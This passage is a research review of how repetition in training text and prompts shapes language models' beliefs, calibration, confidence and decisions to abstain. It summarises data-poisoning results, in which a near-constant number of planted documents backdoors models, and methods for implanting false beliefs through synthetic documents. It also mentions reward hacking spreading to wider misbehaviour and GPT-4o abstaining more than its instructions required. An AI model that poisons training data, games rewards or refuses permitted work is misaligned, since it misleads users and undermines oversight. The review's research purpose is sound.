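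Models can also pick up a belief that their training text rarely states. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions to reflect one belief about the self, such as being incapable or being lovable, but words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. They then gave the models a questionnaire on matters absent from the training, including how to cope with a situation and how to explain it. The models chose the reply that fitted the trained belief in 31% to 41% of cases, up from 17% before training. A general change towards gloomy or cheerful replies could not fully explain this increase. The result makes it harder to predict a model's beliefs by counting how often a corpus states them.

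### How a model could distinguish the true from the common

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting false statements as well as true ones, so any preference for truth that frequency doesn't explain must come from some other pattern in the text.

A model may favor truths over equally frequent errors because errors are harder to predict, since there are many ways to be wrong. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* tested this idea with mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only reproduced the frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When one consistent false rule produced the errors, models of every size gave the correct solution between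 44% and 49%. Most of the shortfall from 50% is explained by the false solutions being slightly shorter.

The same work shows that the usual comparison can easily exaggerate a preference for truth. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the truth and splits the rest equally among ten errors. The truth is then ten times as probable as any one error (Δ = 2.30), although the model has no overall preference for it. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model ranked the correct solution above the error in its training text in 87% of pairs, which looks much stronger than 59%.

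The juice claim resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors. People who believe it all recommend the same remedy and often give the same explanation, so a model can easily predict what they write. On this evidence, pretraining would filter out scattered mistakes to some extent but would do little against a popular myth.

Another possible explanation is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A page that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues built a one-layer model to show how this pattern could teach a network to represent truth. Each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as France and Paris, then Churchill and British. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise,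 both are chosen at random from a set of |*A*| attributes.

A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than to give the correct second attribute a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/|*A*|.

A model that checks the first pair can be confident about the second when the first is true and spread its bets when it is false. If the set of attributes is very large, checking reduces the average loss on the second attribute by

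*H*(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The saving is greatest, at 0.69, when half the examples are true. It falls to 0.056 when 99% are true, but even that was enough for the network to learn the distinction.

The network first has to memorise which attribute belongs to which subject. It can then compare the attribute it reads with the one it has stored. If the two match, their contributions to its internal activity largely cancel out, leaving a shorter vector than a mismatch would. A standard step called normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length, which makes the network's prediction of the next attribute more confident after a match than after a mismatch. When the researchers trained all the parameters, the network memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches of examples and abruptly began to distinguish true from false after about 7,500.

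Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. After two false sentences, the model assigned less than a quarter as much probability to the correct ending of a third sentence as it did after true ones. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true from false sentences raised the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences.

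It is much less clear whether this would help with a widespread falsehood. In the one-layer model, the "true" attribute is by definition the one that usually appears with the subject. If 900 of 1,000 pages recommend juice, a network that learned this way might well treat juice as the true cure and antibiotics as the mismatch. It could do better only if the pages recommending juice also contained errors on matters where most of the corpus is right.

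There is also little direct evidence that falsehoods cluster in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 news articles and found that two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a meeting accurately reported as not having taken place would be labelled "false".

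### Learning which sources to rely on

If a model can use one statement on a page to judge the next, it might also learn that some sources are more reliable than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with a model of 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. The model trained on questions and answers about the aliases, along with separate statements of who each alias stood for. Every statement began with one of two random strings. Statements that began with string A always agreed with the questions and answers, and those that began with string B never did.
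2. The model then trained on statements about new aliases. All of these were correct. A third began with A, a third with B, and a third with a new string that the model had not seen before. This stage contained no questions, so only the string indicated which statements to rely on.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had begun with A than with B. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It was larger when the strings tracked reliability more closely.

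In this experiment, the model saw the A and B statements equally often and learned to predict them equally well, with essentially the same training loss. It could repeat the B statements but used them less in its answers, so it believed them less than the A statements.

When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did best on statements that began with the new string. This doesn't fit neatly with the other results, and the researchers could not explain it. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount B, with little extra trust in A.

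A related method produced a much larger effect. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents that each had a false fact, which they put in a marked place in the prompt. The model's acceptance of new facts in that place rose from 9% to 65% after training with 100 different facts, and to 86% with 10,000. The model learned to treat whatever appeared in that place as true, and this came from seeing many different facts there, not from repetition of one fact.

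Some evidence suggests that the trained model was doing more than going along with the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and looked for words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared hardly more often for false facts than for true ones. However, the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the effect was weaker on false facts from two public datasets.

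Ordinary signs of authority seem to matter less than these artificial markers. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents to cite well-known experts and institutions, invented ones, or nobody, and none of these changes affected how firmly the model held the claim. Replacing technical terms with everyday language did weaken belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic. The documents all agreed with each other, so a source's reputation could matter more on the real web, where a medical journal may contradict a forum.

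### Claims that the training text marks as false

A fact-checker's page may repeat a myth in order to reject it. The few relevant tests suggest that whether this does harm depends on how the page does it.

In the first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, every statement that began with B was wrong, and the model had plenty of evidence of this. It still absorbed some of them. It answered questions about the aliases in the B statements slightly worse than questions about aliases for which it had read no statement. The researchers suggest that the model associated the alias with the wrong person simply because the two appeared together.

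Rewriting the claim worked better in the bushfire study. Models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on corrected versions of the posts asserted arson arrests in 3 of 36 answers, compared with 15 for models trained on the misleading versions and 1 for models trained on neutral text. The reason may be that a corrected post replaces the false story, which a warning label leaves in place, but no experiment described here compares corrections and warning labels directly.

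Distancing language also offers only partial protection. Wu and colleagues presented the same reactions as another person's thoughts or as examples on a therapy worksheet, instead of as the model's own replies. The model shifted less towards the trained belief, but even the presentation with the smallest effect produced 51% to 61% of the original shift. Slocum and colleagues similarly report that a model's awareness that its training documents are false undermines their effect only in extreme cases.

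### How firmly models hold the claims

A claim's plausibility strongly affects whether repetition can implant it. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims, from minor news events to violations of basic physics. Before training, they measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability predicted nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures of belief. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge took more documents, and more varied ones, to implant. In one such case, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 that the model read repeatedly cut belief from 80% to 50%, with the total amount of training unchanged. For more plausible claims, the same substitution did not reduce belief.

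Once a model believed a plausible claim, the belief was hard to remove. Slocum and colleagues told the trained model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, but this reduced its belief only slightly. Asking a model to think for longer made no consistent difference, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. A model that was only told to pretend a claim was true answered direct questions as if it believed the claim, but stopped doing so when told to scrutinise its reasoning, so the trained models were probably not pretending. Larger models held the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

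Evidence from inside the model is less clear-cut. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then trained stricter probes to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes identified most of the falsehoods. They missed only the most plausible ones, which were all of the claims about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. But this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the claims the probes identified. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected that difference.

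An implanted belief may also be too weak to do what its designers intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Training on this behaviour can lead to misbehaviour in unrelated situations. The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents meant to change its beliefs about reward hacking, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

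Sutradhar and Roger found that intensive repetition also has a side effect. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real people and places from fictional ones. Training on a few hundred documents about each of thousands of facts, with the relevant fact always in the prompt, largely avoided this.

All of these experiments concern new beliefs. The evidence on whether familiar beliefs are more stable than unfamiliar ones is indirect. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 models whether statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were true, then asked again after placing 100 other statements in the prompt. Some of these other statements were about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, a cartoon character's underwater home.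 Others used invented names that the models had almost certainly never encountered.

The researchers counted how many true statements each model first accepted and then stopped accepting. With invented names in the prompt, the median model gave up about half its correct beliefs about cities. With familiar fiction, it gave up 27%, or 17% when the statements were accurate within their fictional worlds. The pattern was similar for word meanings.

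Dies and colleagues varied the familiarity of the statements they used to disturb the model's beliefs, not the familiarity of the beliefs they tested, so this result is not evidence that models hold common beliefs more firmly. They did find that abandoned beliefs often involved rare concepts or technical terms, which fits the idea that frequently stated facts are more stable. But they describe this analysis as exploratory, and it relied on grouping the abandoned statements and having a language model suggest what each group had in common. Churina and colleagues found instead that common facts shifted more, although they changed the weights, while Dies and colleagues changed only the prompt.

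### Whether the number or the share of documents matters

A corpus of a trillion tokens can contain thousands of false pages that make up a negligible share of it. Adding good text on other subjects shrinks that share but leaves the number of false pages unchanged, so it can help only if the model's belief depends on the share rather than the number.

The strongest evidence that the number of documents can matter more than their share of the training data comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. A successful attack needed about the same number of planted documents at every size. The largest corpus was more than 40 times the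 size of the smallest, so the share needed fell by a similar factor.

This appears to contradict the finding of Gu and colleagues that models learn a fact only when it makes up a large enough share of the text. In fact the two are roughly compatible. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the minimum share fell with model size to the power of about 1.15. Souly and colleagues increased the amount of training text along with model size. If the two grow in proportion, the minimum number of documents changes as

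*M* × *M*^(−1.15) = *M*^(−0.15),

where *M* is the size of the model. A model 20 times larger would then need about a third fewer documents, which is not far from constant. The comparison is rough, since one study concerns biographies and the other concerns attacks, but it suggests that larger models make up for larger corpora by learning from a smaller share.

An attack of this kind also has an advantage over most false claims. It usually trains the model to respond in a certain way to an unusual phrase, and the planted documents are the only ones in the corpus that show how to respond to it, however much other text the developer adds. The juice claim, by contrast, has to compete with pages that recommend antibiotics in answer to the same question.

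For contested claims, the balance between the two sides seems to matter more than the number of repetitions. When 10% of the text was false in the experiment by Churina and colleagues, the models read the false version of each fact dozens of times and the true version nine times as often, and they rarely preferred the false one. But the experiment kept the total amount of text fixed, so false statements increased as true ones decreased, and the results cannot fully separate the effect of balance from the effect of repetition. An experiment that held the number of false statements constant and varied the number of true ones could separate them.

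## Frequency, confidence and the decision to act

A model can prefer one answer to another without being at all sure of it, so a preference alone does not support the common claim that repetition makes a model confident and that confidence leads it to act. There is good evidence that gaps in the training text lead to errors, but much less evidence that models are too confident about common facts. Confidence affects what models do in some experiments, but in others they express uncertainty and answer anyway.

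### Three measures of confidence

Answer probability, stated certainty and agreement among repeated answers are three measures of a model's confidence, and they can differ. For a question about kidney infections, the clinic's model might give "antibiotics" a probability of 70%, state that it is 95% sure, and repeat the answer in four of five further attempts. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between answer probability and stated certainty in the four models tested.

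Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the clinic's model answers ten questions with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. If it gets nine of the first ten and six of the second ten right, it is perfectly calibrated. If it gets seven and five right, its confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and 10 points too high in the second. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 15 points.

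Confidence can also help tell right answers from wrong ones even when the percentages are off. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means confidence separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it doesn't help. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. In the example with seven and five right answers, the AUROC is 0.60. Changing 90% to 70% and 60% to 50% would fix the calibration but leave the AUROC the same, because the answers would stay in the same order.

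### Why rare facts lead to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects a model's errors to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. The argument concerns base models and applies even if every statement in the corpus is true.

1. Producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random errors. Any language model can take this test if a program counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that when there are many more possible errors than truths, a calibrated model produces errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this test.
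2. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's, so a model can only guess the birthday of someone whom its corpus never mentions.
3. The facts that appear once indicate how many are missing. Suppose 20% of the statements in a sample concern people who appear in it only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements from the same source would then concern people who do not appear in the sample at all.
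4. Pretraining leads the model to guess. If the corpus usually gives a date after a question about a birthday, a model that usually answered "I don't know" would have a higher loss.

The result is that, with a probability of at least 99%, the share of responses that are wrong is at least

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces responses to which it assigns high probability with how often those responses occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

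Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once. Then *s* is 0.20. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the second term is 0.005, and the third is 0.015. If δ is zero, at least 18% of the model's responses to questions about birthdays will be wrong.

Even a model that remembered every birthday after a single exposure would make errors at nearly this rate, because it would still get wrong the birthdays of people it had never read about. The rate therefore does not show that models get facts wrong because they have seen them only once. Real models often need many exposures to learn a fact, as Gu and colleagues found with their invented biographies, so they probably make more errors than this minimum.

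Errors of this kind aren't inevitable in a finished assistant, since post-training could teach it to admit doubt. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of a birthday gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so it scores better than an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who select and train models to do well on these tests may therefore be rewarding them for guessing.

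The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, and should say that it doesn't know.

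### Whether models are too sure of common answers

Language models make errors on subjects that are rare in their training text, but this does not imply that they are too confident on common ones. Pretraining gives some reason to expect that they are not, because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus rather than exaggerating them. Kalai and colleagues note that base models are often well calibrated, and that GPT-4 was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning than after it. If repetition in the corpus were the main cause of overconfidence, base models should be overconfident too.

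Post-training can have a large effect. Kumaran and colleagues had to rescale GPT-4o's answer probabilities with a temperature of 4.1 to make them match its accuracy. In a choice between two answers, this would turn a probability of 99% into about 75%.

A model can be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still be overconfident about popular myths. If 90% of pages recommend juice for a kidney infection, a model that gives juice a probability of 90% matches its corpus but is badly overconfident about medicine. The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the training text is free of errors.

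A correlation between frequency and confidence is weak evidence that repetition makes models overconfident. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's average confidence rose from 0.68 for tokens that appeared 10 to 100 times in a dataset to 0.88 for those that appeared more than 100,000 times. But common tokens such as "the" are often easy to predict, so higher confidence in them may be justified. Similarly, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicted whether models recalled it correctly. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar relationship for the frequency of the person or thing in question and of the particular name used for it. A well-calibrated model should therefore be more confident about common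 facts, because it is more often right about them.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) analysed right and wrong answers separately to account for accuracy. They asked six models who directed certain films and who performed certain songs, and asked three of them where basketball players were born. They had no access to the training data, so they counted the Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the subject of the question and the model's answer. They calculated how closely this count tracked the answer's probability, controlling for how well known the subject and the answer were.

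Among wrong answers, the correlation was 0.18 to 0.50 for films and 0.14 to 0.66 for songs, depending on the model. For birthplaces it was close to zero, perhaps because a player and a city rarely appear in the same article. Larger models in the same family showed the pattern about as strongly as smaller ones.

Ni and colleagues interpret this as a sign that popularity may contribute to overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated model could produce the same pattern. Suppose such a model gives 100 common answers with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives 100 rare answers with 30% confidence and gets 30 right. Of its 90 wrong answers, the 20 common ones have 80% confidence and the 70 rare ones have 30%. Looking only at wrong answers therefore can't show that a model is too sure of common answers. Showing that would require comparing confidence with accuracy at each level of frequency.

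Other results from the same experiments suggest that models may be most overconfident about rare pairings. For films and songs, the Wikipedia count alone identified correct answers better than the model's own confidence did. Adding the count to a predictor that already used confidence raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. The simplest explanation is that, of two answers given with equal confidence, the one that appears more often with the subject is more likely to be right. If so, the models gave too little weight to frequency in these cases.

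The models' wrong answers were sometimes better known than the right ones and sometimes more obscure. When ChatGPT got a basketball player's birthplace wrong, its typical answer was a much better-known city, with Wikipedia pages in 186 languages compared with 75 for the right city. When it named the wrong director, its typical answer was a more obscure person, with pages in 5 languages compared with 21 for the right director.

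A model's stated confidence may have little to do with how often the subject of a question appeared in its training data. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training data that influences stated confidence. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request to state a confidence. They then estimated each document's influence on the stated confidence by checking whether training on the document and training on the model's response would change the weights in similar directions.

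In a 13-billion-parameter model, documents about the subject won 0.78 comparisons for each one won by general text about confidence. In two 7-billion-parameter models, they won 1.16 and 1.42. The larger model may therefore have learned more about how people express certainty than about when certainty is justified. But the method is rough because it considers only a few documents and selects them by shared words.

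The way a model turns its uncertainty into words may also contribute to overconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small set of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them substantially improved calibration. The study tested only post-trained models, so its results can't show whether the components took on this role during pretraining or later.

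### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some parts of a model directly affect how closely its predictions follow word frequencies. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined neurons, the network's individual units, in the final layer of several small models. A model gives each token a score, called a logit, and a standard function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues found two kinds of neuron that change the probabilities in different ways.

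Entropy neurons make the model less confident while barely affecting which token it ranks first. They add to the model's internal activity in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. The final normalisation step then rescales the total activity to a standard size, so the added activity shrinks the rest, and the logits shrink with it. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the logits inside the model changes these to 67%, 24% and 9%, the same effect as doubling the temperature.

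When a language model is uncertain about the next token, its predictions tend to move towards the overall frequencies of tokens in the training corpus. Token frequency neurons help control this movement by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

One such neuron, in a model with 410 million parameters, unexpectedly suppressed common tokens and promoted rare ones, which brought the model's predictions closer to the corpus frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that this neuron partly corrects the excess. Michaelov and colleagues' models also gave common words slightly too much probability.

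Both kinds of neuron seem to protect the model against confident errors. In GPT-2 Small, a strong entropy neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong. These results concern single tokens, though. A neuron that promotes "the" over "thee" does not make a model more confident that juice cures infections, and the frequency of the word "juice" is unlikely to have much effect on a medical recommendation.

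### Two opposite results on stated certainty

Two studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether a model's stated confidence indicates that it is right. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, which means the models were usually more confident when they were wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report AUROCs of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for another.

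| | Mason and Anand | Meyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Questions | Included many designed to make models invent an answer | 100 trivia questions, of which 99 remained after checking |
| Typical error | Describing something that does not exist | Giving the wrong answer to a question that has a right one |
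| AUROC of stated certainty | 0.28–0.36 | 0.956 and 0.937 |

The kind of question is probably an important part of the explanation. Mason and Anand asked about things like a syndrome with a made-up name and a conference talk that never took place. Half of the 200 questions in their main set had no correct answer, so the right response to those was to decline. A model that accepted the false premise could describe the syndrome fluently and then state that it was sure. The trivia questions all had answers, and the models got more than 90% of them right.

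The models also differ, and the more capable ones may be better at judging their own answers. Both the models and the questions changed between the two studies, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. The higher figures are also imprecise because the two models made only nine and eight errors.

Checking the answers by hand showed that automatic scoring had marked four correct answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5 as wrong, for example because an answer gave a fuller name than the answer key. Such errors make a model look overconfident when it was confident in a correct answer.

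Mason and Anand's result fits poorly with the idea that repetition is what makes models confident. The models were most confident on questions about made-up syndromes, which should be almost or entirely absent from the training text. But they had seen the form of such an answer many times. Citations are a clearer example. The models were more decisive, token by token, when they invented a citation than when they gave a real one, because they could easily produce the usual format of names and a year. Frequency may therefore make a model confident by making the style of an answer familiar, even when the content is new.

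A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked for. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence in two ways without changing its meaning. The rewording alone moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, which would matter if the clinic used such a threshold to decide which replies a doctor should check.

### Agreement on a shared mistake

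Asking a model the same question several times, rather than asking how sure it is, still misses some errors. Meyer and colleagues asked each trivia question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the original. The AUROC of this measure was only 0.765 and 0.790. In four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, all three new answers repeated the mistake.

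Repeated answers from one model all come from the same weights, so they are not independent evidence. If the clinic's model gives juice a probability of 90%, the chance that three more answers all recommend juice is 0.9³, or 73%. At a temperature of 0.5, these figures rise to 99% and 96%. Agreement measures how concentrated the model's answers are. Repeated sampling can expose a guess, such as a birthday that changes each time, but it makes a widespread misconception look well supported.

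This makes agreement among replies least useful where it matters most, when a false claim is common in the training text. A myth that dominates that text could produce the same wrong answer every time, and a clinic that took a majority vote among ten replies would be even less likely to notice the error.

### From confidence to abstaining and asking for help

An assistant that is unsure can decline to answer, ask someone or look for more information. If confidence controls this choice, a model that is wrongly confident that juice will help a patient will recommend it, when a less confident model would refer the patient to a doctor.

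Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. It had to choose one, and got 63.7% right. The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and advised the model that it was better to be safe than sorry. It abstained on 56.6% of them. The lower its confidence in the first round, measured by the probability it gave its answer, the more likely it was to abstain in the second. It abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and each further 10 points of confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted whether it would abstain far better than the difficulty of the question did, though much of the variation remained unexplained.

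To test whether confidence caused the choice, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity when it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with its activity when the preference was weak. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model answered new questions. Pushing towards low confidence made it abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. The accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

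The intervention is strong evidence that the altered activity affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that the activity represents confidence in an answer. The researchers defined high confidence partly by a low probability of abstaining, so the intervention may have changed the model's bias toward abstaining, the fifth option, as well as its confidence in the other four.

In a final experiment, the instructions told the model to choose the fifth option if its confidence was below a given threshold. This option was now described as asking an all-knowing model for help. Both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence strongly affected whether it asked for help. GPT-4o was more cautious than the instructions required. When it was 80% confident, it asked for help half the time at a threshold of 46%, even though the instructions called for it to answer. Gemma 3 27B rarely asked for help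 until the researchers reworded the instructions, so a model's use of its confidence can depend heavily on their wording.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models hardly used their stated certainty at all. Right answers earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and wrong answers cost a penalty that varied from 0.1 to 100 points. A model that wants the highest expected score should answer only if its confidence is at least

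λ/(1 + λ),

where λ is the penalty. This is the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, written in terms of the penalty instead of the threshold. At a penalty of 10 points, a model should be at least 91% sure before it answers. At 100 points, it should be at least 99% sure.

The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but its choices followed the rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence made almost no difference. When the researchers instead applied the rule to each model's stated confidence, all the scores improved. Stated confidence therefore contained useful information that did not affect the models' decisions.

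These findings can be partly reconciled. Kumaran and colleagues made abstaining an ordinary numbered option and either encouraged caution or stated a threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. The models and questions also differed. Even in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, one further model abstained only 4% of the time, so they left it out of the analysis. Confidence can guide a model's decision to answer, but low confidence does not always lead it to abstain.

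Neither study gave the models real tools or help, so neither shows whether a lack of confidence would lead the clinic's agent to search a medical database. An agent might also search out of habit when it is already sure.

### Changing an answer after criticism

Confidence also affects whether a model keeps its answer when someone disagrees. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. They had invented the other model so that they could control its advice exactly. In some cases Gemma could see its first answer, and in others they replaced that answer with "xx".

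Gemma was less likely to change an answer it had been confident about, but it gave far too much weight to disagreement. If *p* is its initial confidence and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who chooses the other option, its confidence should fall to

*p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*).

This is below a half only when *p* is less than *a*, so a model should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the model is. An adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, so their advice should have no effect.

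| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which a model should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

These figures come from cases in which Gemma could not see its first answer. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it by close to the right amount.

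After opposing advice, Gemma switched answers in 39% of cases when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 points, although it added no new information about the city. Gemma wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. In an easier task, the researchers sometimes showed it a wrong answer as if it had been its own, and it changed 74.5% of these answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones.

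In an ordinary conversation, the clinic's model can see what it has already told a patient. An early recommendation of juice might therefore become harder to correct simply because it is already in the conversation, no matter how often the claim appeared in training. A patient's objection could still change the model's answer, but the same objection might also make it abandon a correct recommendation of antibiotics.

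## What repetition inside the prompt does

A patient who insists three times that juice will help adds three copies of the claim to the conversation, and a web search that returns three pages with the same recommendation similarly repeats it. Neither changes the model's weights. In controlled experiments, most models favour information that the prompt repeats, and the number of copies influences them much more than the number of separate sources.

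### How a model copies from its prompt

A language model processes text in a series of layers, many of which contain attention heads. These heads bring in information from earlier in the prompt. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights sum to 1.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type of attention head that continues patterns already present in the prompt. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", these induction heads make "sat on the mat" more likely to come next. The process needs two heads in different layers:

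1. A head in an earlier layer gives each token information about the token before it. The position of "sat" then holds a record that "cat" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head gives a high weight to any position whose record matches "cat". This picks out "sat".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "sat", which makes it more probable as the next token.

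The same steps then lead from "sat" to "on", and so on through the phrase.

Induction heads also work on sequences that the model has never seen. A standard test uses 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second half only by copying from the first, which it learned to do during training.

In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that copying could predict the right token at 31.7% of positions in a large training corpus, because that token and the one before it had already appeared as a pair earlier in the context. They then trained a billion-parameter model without rewarding its predictions at those positions. It became much worse at repeating random sequences, but it could still learn many other tasks from examples in its prompt. After five examples, it correctly named the capitals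 of 42% of countries, compared with 30% for a model trained normally.

Later work gives induction heads a narrower role than Olsson and colleagues did when they suggested that these heads might account for most of what models learn from their prompts. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hardly affected the ability to learn a task from ten examples, as long as the researchers left intact a second type of head, which represents the task the examples have in common. Disabling the second type impaired that ability much more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, nevertheless concludes that larger models retrieve tokens by matching repeated sequences,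 though the mechanism is more complex.

A simple calculation shows how copies could add up without any judgment about whether a claim is true. Suppose that one head attends only to forum posts recommending juice and a medical article recommending antibiotics, and gives the article three times as much weight as each post. With *k* identical posts, the share of its attention that goes to juice is

*k*/(*k* + 3).

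This is 25% for one post, 50% for three and 63% for five. The calculation shows that a model can favour a more reliable source and still give more weight to an unreliable one that appears often enough. It doesn't predict what the clinic's model would recommend, because a real model has many heads and later layers can correct for duplicates.

### Separating truth from familiarity

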